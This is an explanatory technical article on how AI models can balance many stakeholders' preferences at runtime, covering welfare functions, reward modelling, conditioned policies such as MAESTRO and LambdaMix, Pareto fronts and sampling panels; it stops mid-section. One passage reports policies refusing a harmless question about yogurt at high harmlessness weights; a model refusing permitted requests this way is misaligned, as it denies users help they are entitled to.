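# Runtime preference weighting in AI models: from a few objectives to many individual stakeholders

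## What is a runtime aggregation dial, and what does it set?

A runtime aggregation dial is a setting that changes how a trained AI model balances several people's preferences, without retraining the model. "Aggregation" is the economist's word for turning many people's preferences into one decision, and "runtime" means while the model is in use.

An early working example from DeepMind is *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), which describes a system that writes one statement for a small group whose members disagree. Four or five people in the UK each typed an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the speed limit. A language model with 70 billion parameters used the opinions to draft 16 candidate statements, and a second model predicted how strongly each person would agree with each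 draft. A welfare function, which combines everyone's utilities (how well each person does) into one number, then scored the drafts, and the group saw the highest-scoring one.

The dial is the welfare function, which an operator can replace at any time without changing either language model. One version takes the average predicted agreement, another uses only the predicted agreement of the person who agrees least, and a single number sets where the function falls between the two.

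In this experiment, Bakker and colleagues compared several settings of the dial and found no reliable difference in the group's average agreement or in the agreement of its least satisfied member. They point out that the statements with the highest average agreement already did well with dissenters. The 16 drafts, all from one model, may also have been too alike for the setting to matter much.

Shared assistants have since become ordinary products. *'Bringing Claude Tag into Slack is about making AI multiplayer'* (Hale, 2026) describes a shared instance of Anthropic's Claude that colleagues can tag in Slack, a workplace chat service. But the models are mostly still designed for one user. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that standard chat formats have a single slot for the user, so messages from several colleagues arrive as if one person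 had typed them. They also observe that training usually reduces everyone's feedback to one score. A review of research on such assistants, *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), describes the same pattern.

### Rewards and policies

That score comes from a reward function, which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number r(x, y). A higher number means a better response by some standard, such as how much a given person likes it or how harmless it is. A stakeholder is a person or group with their own reward function.

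People are bad at stating such numbers directly, so developers show them two responses and ask which is better. The Bradley–Terry model links the answers to rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

When two responses have equal rewards, a person has a 50% chance of choosing either one. If one response's reward is higher by 1, the chance of choosing it is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) derive the formula for these probabilities by assuming that a person perceives each response's reward plus a random error and picks the response with the larger total. Developers then look for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

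The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes none of the predicted choices. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, comparisons therefore reveal only relative rewards. The comparisons can't show where zero lies on a person's scale, which matters little in ordinary training but does matter when several people's rewards go into the same welfare function.

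A policy is the model seen as a rule π that gives each possible response a probability, π(y | x). Training could simply push the policy towards the highest reward. But a learned reward function is only accurate for responses similar to the ones people compared, and a policy can drift towards odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore pick a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training, and charge a price for moving away from it. They look for the policy that maximises

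(average reward) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the responses that the policy produces. It is zero when the two policies agree, and β sets the price. The problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned into a training method:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

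The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by the exponential of its reward over β, then divides by the normaliser Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference policy produces only two statements, A with reward 3 and B with reward 2.67, each 50% of the time. With β = 1, the best policy produces A 58% of the time. With β = 0.1, it produces A 96% of the time. For real text, Z(x) sums over too many responses to compute, so training only approximates this optimum. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt also leaves the best policy unchanged, because it multiplies the exponentials and Z(x) by the same factor.

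### Weighted sums and the Pareto front

The usual way to combine K reward functions is a weighted sum, w₁r₁ + … + w_K·r_K. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, and the set of all such weight vectors is called the simplex. The simplex is a line segment for two rewards and a triangle for three, and each further reward adds a dimension.

The closed-form optimum suggests that a developer could, in principle, train once per reward and set these weights afterwards. Because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, the best policy for a weighted sum of rewards is, up to normalisation, the product of the best policies for the individual rewards, each raised to the power of its weight.

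The Pareto front is the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Maximising a weighted sum with every weight above zero always leads to a point on the front, since if one objective could improve without another getting worse, the sum could be higher. But some points on the front can't be reached with any weights. Suppose three possible statements are worth (4, 1), (1, 4) and (2, 2) to two people. All three are on the front. If the weights sum to 1, (2, 2) always scores 2, while one of the other two always scores at least 2.5, so no weighted sum selects the compromise.

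Knowing the Pareto front also doesn't settle which point on it to use. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) criticize much of the earlier work for leaving decision-makers with a long list of Pareto-efficient policies and no guidance on how to weigh the trade-offs.

### Three dials that look alike

Objective weights set how much each goal counts for one user. In a typical test, *MATO* (2026) shifts the weight from helpfulness to humour in steps of 0.2. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, write the weights into the prompt ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful") and train a model to follow them. In *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026), the user supplies a weight vector that steers a frozen model while it generates text. The person who chooses these weights usually also reads the answer, and can change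 them back if the answer is bad.

Stakeholder weights set how much each person's reward counts in a decision that all of them share. Yang and colleagues describe a shared assistant's task as maximising w₁U₁ + … + w_N·U_N, where U_i is user i's utility, subject to rules about authority and privacy. The algebra is the same as for objective weights, which is probably why people confuse the two, but the meaning is very different. Giving a chief executive a weight of 0.5 and ten engineers 0.05 each is a decision about power, which preference data cannot settle. Yang and colleagues take these weights as given.

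The third dial is the parameter p of a family of welfare functions, the p-means. For N stakeholders with positive utilities u₁ to u_N,

M_p = [(u₁^p + … + u_N^p) / N]^(1/p)

At p = 1, the formula gives the average. It is undefined at p = 0, so the geometric mean (the N-th root of the product) replaces it there. As p goes to minus infinity, the result approaches the minimum. Lower values of p give more importance to whoever is worst off. Bakker and colleagues used the same family of formulas, with an "inequality aversion" equal to 1 − p.

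Suppose three people value statement A at 1, 4 and 4, and statement B at 2, 3 and 3. For A, the average is 3, the geometric mean is about 2.52 (the cube root of 16), and the minimum is 1.

| Setting | A (1, 4, 4) | B (2, 3, 3) | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p = 1, average | 3 | 2.67 | A |
| p = 0, geometric mean | 2.52 | 2.62 | B |
| p → −∞, minimum | 1 | 2 | B |

The winner switches at roughly p = 0.2. Stakeholder weights can produce the same switch, because B also wins under the weighted average if the first person has more than half of the total weight. If the second person is the one who dislikes the popular answer on the next question, a low p protects them just as it protected the first person, because the p-mean treats everyone alike, but the weights still favour the first person. The minimum can also select options that no weighted sum could, such as the (2, 2) compromise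 in the example with two people.

However, a policy that flips a coin between (4, 1) and (1, 4) gives both people 2.5 on average, which is more than 2. Kim and colleagues, who build small sets of policies to cover the whole range of p, distinguish two ways to score such a policy. One applies the p-mean to each outcome and then averages the results, so the minimum is 1 whichever way the coin lands. The other averages each person's rewards first, which makes the minimum 2.5. The first method suits a single decision, and the second suits a policy that runs many times.

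The missing zero point also causes trouble here. Adding 1 to every utility in the table makes A worth 2, 5 and 5 and B worth 3, 4 and 4. No comparison data could distinguish these numbers from the old ones, yet the geometric mean now favours A, because the product of A's utilities has gone from 16 to 50 and the product of B's from 18 to 48. Ranking by the minimum gives the same result if everyone's utilities shift by the same amount, but it can change if each person's shift by a different amount. A developer who fits each person's rewards separately faces this second problem, because each person's zero must also be set separately. Only ranking by the average is unaffected by both kinds of shift.

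*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a different one-parameter family, built from exponentials, which also includes the average and the minimum. Its choices don't change if the same constant is added to everyone's scores. They can still change if different constants are added to different people's scores, because in the formula those constants act exactly like hidden stakeholder weights. Bakker and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that scores are comparable between people. Some assumption of this kind seems unavoidable for any p below 1, and it won't come from the data.

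### One output for everyone, or one each

All of this assumes everyone gets the same statement. If each person could get their own, the first would get B and the other two would get A, for utilities of 2, 4 and 4. Neither shared statement gives all three people utilities this high, and choosing statements individually doesn't require a welfare function.

A lot of the research on diverse preferences is about this easier problem. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns a separate reward function for each user, as a weighted combination of a few shared ones, to generate personalised responses. The weights describe what each user likes, not how much that user should count relative to others.

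People often propose personalisation methods for shared decisions too, with good reason, since both problems start from an estimate of what each person wants. Park and colleagues use the same learned representation of people's rewards for both. They compute a separate policy for each person when personalising, but combine the rewards first and compute one policy for a shared model. A personalisation method can therefore provide the inputs to a shared decision, but someone still has to choose the rule that combines them, and users' satisfaction with their own policies is weak evidence that the combined policy is good.

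People who share an output also have a reason to exaggerate their preferences. In an example from Park and colleagues, one person favours the first of two answers by 60 to 40, and everyone else favours the second by 80 to 20. The rule takes the lowest support that anyone gives each answer and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the first answer a third. If the dissenter instead reports about 87 to 13, the outcome becomes 60 to 40, which is what they wanted. This works however many others there are. With personalised outputs, the same lie would only make the liar's own answers worse.

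All these dials have been tested only at small scale. Lee and colleagues tested up to three objectives in October 2026. Groups in the DeepMind study had at most five members, partly because the prompt had room for only a handful of opinions. Bakker and colleagues say that many thousands would require a different architecture. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on conflicts between users and found that leading models often fail to keep their priorities stable, but fixed rules determined the right answer in those tests, and the study leaves general preference aggregation to future work.

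A public assistant can affect millions of people. If each person counts as a separate objective, the weight vector has millions of entries, and someone has to estimate a reward function for each person, often from a few comparisons.

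## How does one model follow a weight vector, and how many objectives has this handled?

A conditioned policy is a single model that takes the weight vector as an input and changes its behaviour accordingly. Lee and colleagues trained one in 8.95 GPU hours. They also trained a separate policy for every setting of two objectives in steps of 0.1, which required eleven training runs and about 102 GPU hours.

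Training with reinforcement learning repeats four steps:

1. Draw a weight vector w from the simplex.
2. Give the model a prompt together with w, and generate a response.
3. Score the response with all K reward functions.
4. Make the response more likely if the weighted sum of its rewards is relatively high, and less likely if it is low.

Suppose the model produces a refusal that scores 2 for harmlessness and −1 for helpfulness, and a full answer that scores −0.5 for harmlessness and 2 for helpfulness. With weights of 0.8 on harmlessness and 0.2 on helpfulness, the refusal's weighted score is 1.4 and the answer's is 0, so the update favours refusing. If the weights are swapped, the refusal's score is −0.4 and the answer's is 1.5. The question is the same, so the model can only score well under both weightings if its behaviour depends on w.

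Over many repetitions, this maximises the average of w·J(w) across the distribution the developer draws weights from. Here J(w) lists the average rewards the policy earns when its input is w. The two main design choices are therefore where w enters the model and which weights to train on.

### Where the weights enter

The easiest way to give a model the weights is to put them in the prompt. In an early version, *Rewards-in-Context* (2024), Yang, Pan and colleagues used target scores instead of weights. They scored existing responses on every objective, added the scores to the prompts, and trained the model to imitate the responses. Bad responses are useful for training too, because their low scores label them as bad. At runtime, a formula converts the user's weights into target scores for the prompt.

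Converting weights into target scores is a weak point. In the version Yang, Pan and colleagues used in their experiments, every objective with a weight of at least 1/K, where K is the number of objectives, gets its highest score in the training data as its target. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *ParetoHqD* that this can't capture the different trade-offs. With equal weights, all K targets are set to their maximum, even if no response could reach them all.

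He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, put the weights into the prompt and train with reinforcement learning. They also penalise the policy when its average rewards differ too much from the weight vector. In their toy example, a fisherman can fish or gather wood. Policies trained on a plain weighted sum mostly did one of the two jobs, whereas the penalised policy kept to the requested mix. But the penalty treats a weight of 0.7 as a target reward level, which only makes sense if rewards and weights are on the same scale.

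Preference weights can also change the model's parameters. Conditional Language Policy, a 2024 framework by Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, combines several copies of some parameters in proportions set by w. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as injecting the weights into the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate words to one another. In *Meta-Aligner*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead add a learned function of w to the model's last internal state before each token (a word or piece of a word).

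Xu and colleagues also train a small network to predict suitable weights from the prompt. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Preference Orchestrator*, arguing that users struggle to choose weights and that drawing them at random wastes training on irrelevant combinations. Predicting weights seems sensible for one user's objectives, but with stakeholder weights, a learned network would set how much each person counts on each question.

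### MAESTRO: choosing which weights to train on

In MAESTRO, Lee and colleagues put a short description of each objective after the percentages in the prompt. The method's main contribution concerns the distribution of training weights.

Earlier methods fix this distribution in advance, often as a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter α per objective. For two objectives, α = (1, 1) makes all weightings equally likely, (5, 5) produces mostly balanced ones, and (0.5, 0.5) favours the extremes. Lee and colleagues trained with each of these on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an assistant. The (5, 5) setting gave the best results for harmlessness against helpfulness but the worst for humour against helpfulness, which a developer wouldn't know before training.

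Maximising an average also lets a model perform poorly on rare weightings. Suppose 10% of sampled weightings come from a difficult region, and a change to the policy loses 0.1 there but gains 0.1 everywhere else. The average rises by 0.08, so training favours the change.

MAESTRO therefore turns training into a game:

max over the policy, min over α, of the average of w·J(w) for w drawn from Dirichlet(α)

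Each round begins with an update to the minimising side, called the adversary. The algorithm draws eight weight vectors, generates a response for each, and estimates how raising each α_i would change the average weighted score. It then multiplies each α_i by exp(−η·g_i), where g_i is that estimate and η is a step size. This shifts the distribution towards weights with low scores. The policy then trains on 64 prompts with weights drawn from the new distribution.

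However, a low score doesn't always mean the model handles those weights badly. When two objectives conflict, balanced weights can score lower than extreme ones even under the best possible policy, because no response does well on both. The adversary could then keep directing training to weights where little improvement is possible. Comparing each score with the best achievable one would avoid this, but would require knowing what that is.

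In tests on BeaverTails, a dataset with many harmful questions, the method scored 0.760 on its worst-served weighting of harmlessness and helpfulness, against 0.407 for the best competing method. The competitor that used the least compute, which merges separately trained experts, took 18.53 GPU hours. All the experiments used Llama-2-7B, an old and small model.

Some of the other findings matter for anyone who wants a longer weight vector:

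- **Faulty rewards.** At high harmlessness weights, policies trained on HH-RLHF refused harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model gave refusals high scores, and the dial made that mistake more visible.
- **Objectives that don't conflict.** In a summarisation task, one pair of reward functions ranked responses almost independently. MAESTRO then gave nearly the same summary at every setting.
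- **New objectives.** A policy trained on one pair of objectives could follow weights on another pair when only the text of the prompt changed. Its scores covered a range four to five times as wide as those of the base model with the same prompts.

Conditioning on w also weakens each reward relative to the KL penalty. A reward has weight 1 when an expert is trained on it alone, but its average weight is only 1/K when a conditioned policy is trained on K objectives with symmetric draws of w. Lee and colleagues prove that if the policy ignores w, the penalty β must shrink by a factor of K for each reward to have the same influence as in its own expert. A policy that follows w well needs a smaller reduction. Reducing β improved the results, but those runs also allowed more total drift from the reference policy, which may explain part of the gain. With a thousand stakeholders, a policy that ignores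 w would need β reduced by a factor of a thousand to preserve the influence of a preference that only one of them holds. A preference they all share would keep its full influence without any reduction, because its weights would add up.

### LambdaMix: one adapter per objective

LambdaMix, from November 2026, puts the weights into the parameters. It builds on low-rank adapters, which leave a model's large weight matrices frozen and add to each one the product of two much thinner matrices. Training only changes the thin ones. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, give each objective its own adapter and set each matrix of the model to

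W(w) = W₀ + c · (w₁B₁A₁ + … + w_K·B_K·A_K)

where W₀ is the frozen matrix, B_i·A_i is the adapter for objective i, and c is a constant. The same w also weights the rewards in the update. With w = (0.7, 0.3), the model generates with 70% of the first adapter and 30% of the second, and the update scores its responses with the same proportions. Every adapter in the mixture learns from the combined score, so the "helpfulness adapter" isn't a helpfulness expert in the usual sense. It has only ever learned to work as part of a mixture.

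Karouzos and Aletras tested LambdaMix at eleven weight settings on Qwen3.5-9B, a model with about 9 billion parameters. Average helpfulness varied by 1.931 points between the lowest and highest setting, and harmlessness by 1.982. With a version of Conditional Language Policy that states the weights in the prompt, the ranges were 0.300 and 0.379. LambdaMix also beat the prompt version on both scores at equal weights, which suggests that its wider ranges don't just come from terrible results at some settings.

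This doesn't show that putting weights in the prompt works badly in general. Karouzos and Aletras didn't test MAESTRO, whose prompt-conditioned policy moved from a direct answer to a refusal as the weights changed. LambdaMix also had two adapters where the prompt version had one, and so twice as many trainable parameters. But both used the same base model, data and number of training responses, and extra capacity alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than five to one.

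A further experiment supports using the same vector in both places. When Karouzos and Aletras varied the adapter mixture in training but kept the reward weights equal, the helpfulness range fell to 0.116. All mixtures then train towards the same goal, so nothing makes the adapters differ. When they varied only the reward weights, the range was 0.138. The model then receives conflicting goals without any input that distinguishes them.

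Adjusting the weights works on average, but the scores of individual answers can move the wrong way. For a question about manipulative marketing, harmlessness scored 10.6 with all the weight on harmlessness and 5.8 with equal weights, but rose to 7.8 with no weight on harmlessness.

### Putting rewards on one scale

If helpfulness scores vary by about 2 points between responses and harmlessness scores by 0.1, equal weights don't give the two objectives equal influence. LambdaMix therefore generates eight responses per prompt and standardises each reward within that group, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, before it applies the weights.

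Whether standardising helps depends on the task. Karouzos and Aletras compare whole sets of results using hypervolume, the area of score combinations that at least one setting of the dial matches or beats. For helpfulness and harmlessness, standardising raised hypervolume on all four models they tried, for example from 0.848 to 0.874 on Qwen3.5-9B. For maths problems with formatting rules, it helped two models and hurt two, and for rewriting comments to hide personal details, it hurt both models tested. In the maths task, both scores already lay between 0 and 1, so standardising had less to correct. Dividing by a small standard deviation can then inflate unimportant differences.

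Other methods standardise rewards at different points. Yang, Pan and colleagues rescale each reward once over the whole dataset. MAESTRO trains its policy on raw rewards, and only its adversary uses a rescaled score, based on how each response ranks in its batch.

Standardising each stakeholder's rewards within the group of responses adds a hidden set of stakeholder weights that change from prompt to prompt. Suppose one person's rewards for eight responses range from 0.50 to 0.52 and another's from 0 to 1. After standardisation, both have about the same influence on the update, even if the first is nearly indifferent and the second has a strong view. Without standardisation, the second person dominates. Their wider range may reflect either strong preferences or careful answers, because under the Bradley–Terry model larger reward differences come from more consistent choices.

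### Has anyone gone to ten?

*Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) trained one model on ten objectives, but without reward functions. It uses a single adapter with several directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Eight of these strengths are ordinary learned parameters. The others are the entries of the weight vector w, multiplied by a learned scale for each matrix, so each objective controls one direction.

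For the ten-objective run, Zhong and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer instructions in ten styles, including humorous, philosophical, sycophantic, concise and formal. They then trained the conditioned model to imitate these answers, weighting each style's training loss by its entry in w. The conditioned model reached a hypervolume of 0.12, against 0.01 for merging ten separately trained models. With three styles, the hypervolumes were 0.50 and 0.29. Zhong and colleagues see no sign of performance levelling off.

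The ratio of twelve overstates the improvement in each dimension because hypervolume multiplies across dimensions. An advantage of 28% in each of ten dimensions is enough to produce it. The three-style result corresponds to about 20% per dimension, so the improvement didn't fade as styles were added.

The ten-objective test also never gave weight to more than four styles at once, because Zhong and colleagues varied the weights in steps of 0.25 and the weights sum to one. None of the 715 weight vectors they evaluated gave all ten styles some weight, which is the normal case when each entry represents a person.

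Imitation is also an easier problem than maximising rewards. The model that minimises a weighted sum of imitation losses reproduces a weighted mixture of the example texts. With weights of 0.5 on humorous and 0.5 on formal, it would be humorous half the time and formal the other half, without needing to find a response that satisfies both. A weighted sum of rewards favours such a compromise when it has the highest total, and a shared decision usually needs one.

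The Panacea experiments with learned or hand-written reward functions go up to three objectives: helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. On two objectives, Zhong and colleagues found that their single model beat eleven separately trained policies, and they suggest that learning about one objective helped with the other. Lee and colleagues' reimplementation of Panacea did worse than merged experts on BeaverTails, which both groups used, with a hypervolume of 7.7 against 8.8. The two groups used different reward models and training set-ups, so it's hard to say which result is more typical.

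Zhong and colleagues also prove that their training method recovers the whole Pareto front if the model can represent the best policy for every weight vector. They call this assumption easy to satisfy. That may be true for three objectives, but with a thousand stakeholders, the main question is whether a model can represent all those policies.

HoE, the method in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025), falls between these extremes. It handles five objectives on a task called HelpSteer. It uses an adapter for each objective, one more for a mixture of objectives, and a router that combines the adapters according to the objectives' weights. Most of the training goes into the single-objective models it starts from.

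| Method | Most objectives tested | Stored with one base model | Forward passes per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAESTRO, Lee and colleagues | 3 | 1 adapter | 1 |
| LambdaMix, Karouzos and Aletras | 2 | 1 adapter per objective | 1 |
| Panacea, Zhong and colleagues | 3 with reward functions, 10 with imitation | 1 adapter, with a direction per objective | 1 |
| HoE, *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* | 5 | 6 adapters and 1 router (for 5 objectives) | 1 |

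All four methods need only one forward pass (one run of the network) per token, because the preference weights act through the prompt or through adapters attached to a single base model. Mixing the predictions of K separate experts would take K passes per token.

More objectives therefore require more storage and training. LambdaMix stores about 6.6 million parameters per objective on Qwen3.5-9B, so a thousand stakeholders would need 6.6 billion, approaching the base model's roughly 9 billion. Its training run required 64,000 scores (32,000 responses on two objectives), and a thousand reward functions would raise that to 32 million. MAESTRO's adapter would stay the same size, but its prompt would have to list a thousand percentages and describe a thousand people.

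## Why does giving every stakeholder a weight make the problem harder?

If a developer already knows everyone's weights, adding stakeholders makes the problem only modestly harder. The weighted sum gets more terms, but it is still one number to maximise. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) conclude in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* that the difficulty of solving a single weighted-sum problem grows only linearly with the number of objectives.

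A runtime dial is harder because the model has to be ready for any weights that someone might choose later.

### Counting the settings

Suppose weights come in steps of 0.1 and sum to 1. Choosing a weight vector for N stakeholders then means dividing ten units of 0.1 among them, and the binomial coefficient C(N+9, N−1) gives the number of ways to do this. There are 66 possible vectors for 3 stakeholders, 92,378 for 10, and about 4.3 × 10^13 for 100.

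The last figure is still too low to be useful because steps this coarse leave most people with no weight, as in Panacea's ten-objective test. Steps of 0.01 would allow all 100 people to have equal weights, but would give about 4.5 × 10^58 possible weight vectors.

A conditioned policy doesn't need to train on every weight vector, because slightly different weights usually call for similar answers and it can learn about one setting from its neighbours. But this only works if the neighbours are close. Allmendinger and colleagues spread at least 100 weight vectors evenly over the simplex, where the largest possible distance is about 1.41. The average distance between two vectors rose from about 0.5 with two objectives to nearly 1 with 14 or more. Beyond 12 objectives, even the closest 10% of vectors to any given one were more than 0.5 away on average. With 14 objectives, a grid of about 100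 vectors can only use weights in steps of 0.5, so each vector gives weight to just one or two objectives.

### Random weights are nearly equal weights

Drawing weights at random avoids the grid, but creates a different problem. Under uniform sampling, every region of the simplex comes up in proportion to its volume. The settings that give one particular person more than half of the weight form a half-size copy of the whole simplex. Halving every length in N−1 dimensions divides the volume by 2^(N−1), and at most one person can hold more than half, so the chance that anyone does is

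N / 2^(N−1)

This is 75% for 3 stakeholders, about 2% for 10, and about 1.6 × 10^−28 for 100.

Training almost never includes weightings that strongly favour a minority, and this gap is harder to dismiss than the absence of near-dictatorships. Among 100 people, the total weight of a bloc of ten averages 0.10, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. It exceeds 0.2 in roughly 0.3% of draws and 0.25 in about one draw in 19,000. If an operator wants to give this bloc a quarter of the say, the model has almost certainly never been trained on such a weighting.

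With many stakeholders, the model also gains little reward from learning to follow the weights. Suppose half of the stakeholders give response A a reward of 1 and response B a reward of 0, and the other half do the opposite. The weights sum to 1 and are drawn uniformly at random. With two stakeholders, a policy that always picks the response with the higher weighted reward scores 0.75 on average, and a policy that ignores the weights scores 0.5. With 100 stakeholders, the two halves nearly always have similar total weights, so the first policy scores only about 0.54, while the second still scores 0.5.

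Changing the sampling distribution helps only partly. A symmetric Dirichlet distribution with every α at 0.01 produces much more extreme weights for 100 people, but in about 70% of draws a single person holds more than half of the total weight. Blocs of ten people with high and roughly equal weights remain rare, and there are 1.7 × 10^13 possible blocs of ten. A developer who knows in advance which blocs matter could train on weights that favour them. The adversary in MAESTRO, which moves training towards weights the model handles poorly, might find some of these blocs automatically, but Lee and colleagues tested it with at most three objectives.

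### Almost everything becomes Pareto-optimal

With two or three objectives, developers can usually get a short list by discarding every candidate that isn't on the Pareto front. This stops working surprisingly quickly as the number of objectives grows.

Take M candidate policies that two people score independently, with no ties, and sort them by the first person's score, best first. The candidate in position k is on the front only if the second person prefers it to all k−1 candidates above it. Otherwise, one of those is better for both people. The scores are independent, so each of the first k candidates is equally likely to be the second person's favourite among them, and the chance is 1/k. The expected size of the front is therefore

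1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M

which is roughly ln M + 0.58. For 1,000 candidates it comes to about 7.5, so the front rules out more than 99% of them.

The argument extends to more people. With three, the candidate in position k has to survive a comparison with the k−1 above it on the two remaining scores, and so on. For 1,000 candidates with independent scores, the averages are:

| Stakeholders | Candidates on the Pareto front, out of 1,000 |
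| --- | --- |
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 10 | 765 |
| 20 | 999 |

A candidate is dominated, and can be ruled out, only if every stakeholder prefers the same alternative to it. Twenty people with independent tastes all prefer A to B about once in a million comparisons, and 1,000 candidates offer about a million ordered pairs, so the expected number of such cases is about one. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, prove that as the number of candidates n grows, dominated candidates disappear once the number of objectives is well above 2.885 · ln n, or 2 · log₂ n, which is about 20 for 1,000 candidates. Bhattacharjee, Ilienko and colleagues (2026), in *From Gaussian to stable and back*, credit this threshold to earlier work by Bollobás and Brightwell. Doubling the number of candidates raises the threshold by only two objectives. With 100 stakeholders, a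 developer would need about 10^15 candidates before expecting to find one that is dominated.

Allmendinger and colleagues observed the same pattern in optimisation problems with 1,024 possible solutions each. Fewer than 5% of the solutions were Pareto-optimal with two objectives, about 50% with seven, and over 99% with 20.

People's tastes are positively correlated, since nearly everyone dislikes gibberish and wrong answers. This makes it more likely that one candidate beats another for everyone. If 100 stakeholders fell into three types, with identical preferences within each type, the front would be the same size as for three people. But unanimity is easily lost in a large group. If each of 1,000 people independently has a 99% chance of preferring A to B, the chance that they all do is about 0.004%.

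So Pareto optimality becomes a very weak standard for a policy. A policy that is terrible for 999 people can still be on the front if it is the best one for the last person. *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation* (2009) points out that optimisation with many objectives therefore needs another way to rank the candidates on the front. The decision now depends almost entirely on the weights or on p.

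Adding objectives also makes progress harder to measure, because hypervolume, the usual score for a set of trade-offs, becomes very slow to compute exactly. For n points and m objectives, the best general algorithm that Allmendinger and colleagues cite takes time that grows roughly as n^(m/3). For 100 points and 30 objectives, this is on the order of 10^20 steps. Estimating the volume from random points avoids this rapid growth in computing time but is less accurate.

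### A few hundred people can stand in for millions

For weighted sums, we can avoid most of these difficulties, even with a million stakeholders, by simply asking a sample of them.

Suppose there is a fixed list of M candidates and every reward lies between 0 and 1. We draw k people at random, with replacement, where each person's chance of selection equals their weight, and score each candidate by the plain average of the drawn people's rewards. The expected value of this average equals the full weighted sum, because people with more weight are drawn more often.

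Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, limits how far off the average can be. For one candidate, the chance of an error of at least ε is at most 2·exp(−2kε²). For M candidates, the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most M times as large. This falls below 1 once

k > ln(2M) / (2ε²)

so at least one panel of that size must approximate the weighted sum on all M candidates. With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, about 380 people are enough. The number of stakeholders N doesn't appear in the formula, so the answer is the same for a city and for the whole world.

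| Candidates | Error allowed | Panel size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.1 | 174 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 381 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 726 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 38,005 |

The first row has 16 candidates, the same as the number of drafts in DeepMind's system for finding agreement. In principle, that system could choose a statement for a whole country from the predicted reactions of 174 people, if the predictions were good. Adding candidates barely increases the number of people needed, while ten times the accuracy requires a hundred times as many people.

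These sizes only guarantee that a good panel exists. If the panel is drawn at random, 611 people are enough to keep the chance of failure below 1% for 1,000 candidates and an error of 0.1. That error is also fairly large. The panel could overrate its favourite by 0.1 and underrate the best candidate by 0.1, so the favourite's true score could be up to 0.2 below the best candidate's.

Mathematicians know this result as the approximate Carathéodory theorem. *Deterministic Factorization of Sparse Polynomials with Bounded Individual Degree* (2018) proves a version of it with the same sampling argument, and *Tight Bounds for Approximate Carathéodory and Beyond* (2015) describes Maurey's lemma, a well-known form in functional analysis. The exact Carathéodory theorem implies that 1,001 suitably weighted people can reproduce the full weighted sum on 1,000 candidates without error. But finding those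 people generally requires knowing everyone's rewards, while a random draw requires only everyone's weights.

Political theorists study a related problem in citizens' assemblies, where randomly chosen people decide for everyone. Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024), in *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, model each person's dissatisfaction with an option as a distance and let the panel pick the option with the lowest total distance to its members. They prove that, for m options, a uniformly drawn panel of order ln(m/ε)/ε² people is enough to keep the population's expected total distance to at most 1 + ε times the lowest possible, however large the population is. They also prove that no selection method can guarantee this with a much smaller panel.

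Small panels can still choose badly. In one example, ten people choose among three options with total distances of 39, 49 and 101, where lower is better. A random panel of two picks the worst option 38% of the time, and the expected total is 1.66 times the lowest. In extreme cases, an unlucky panel's choice can be worse than the best option by a factor that grows with the population. Caragiannis and colleagues show that another selection method, Fair Greedy Capture, limits this factor to a constant, but it requires information about how similar people are to one another.

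Sampling also works for minority blocs. If the operator gives ten people a quarter of the weight, they fill about a quarter of the places on the next panel. No model needs to be trained on that weighting, because the weights only affect who is on the panel.

However, the candidates have to be fixed before the people are drawn. A developer who trains a policy to please 380 particular people is searching through a vast number of possible policies, and may find one that suits only those people. Qiu (2024) analyzes this case for yes-or-no questions in *Representative Social Choice*. The data are pairs of a randomly drawn person and a randomly drawn question. The required number of pairs again doesn't depend on the population size, but it grows with the VC dimension of the possible policies, which is the largest number of questions for which they can produce every possible combination of answers.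 The VC dimension of a large language model is presumably enormous, so this doesn't give a usable panel size for training one. Sampling looks much more promising for choosing between finished drafts.

### Why sampling fails for the minimum

The argument depends on each person having little effect on the aggregate reward. If a million people have equal weight and each has a reward of 1, changing one person's reward to 0 lowers the average by one millionth but lowers the minimum to 0.

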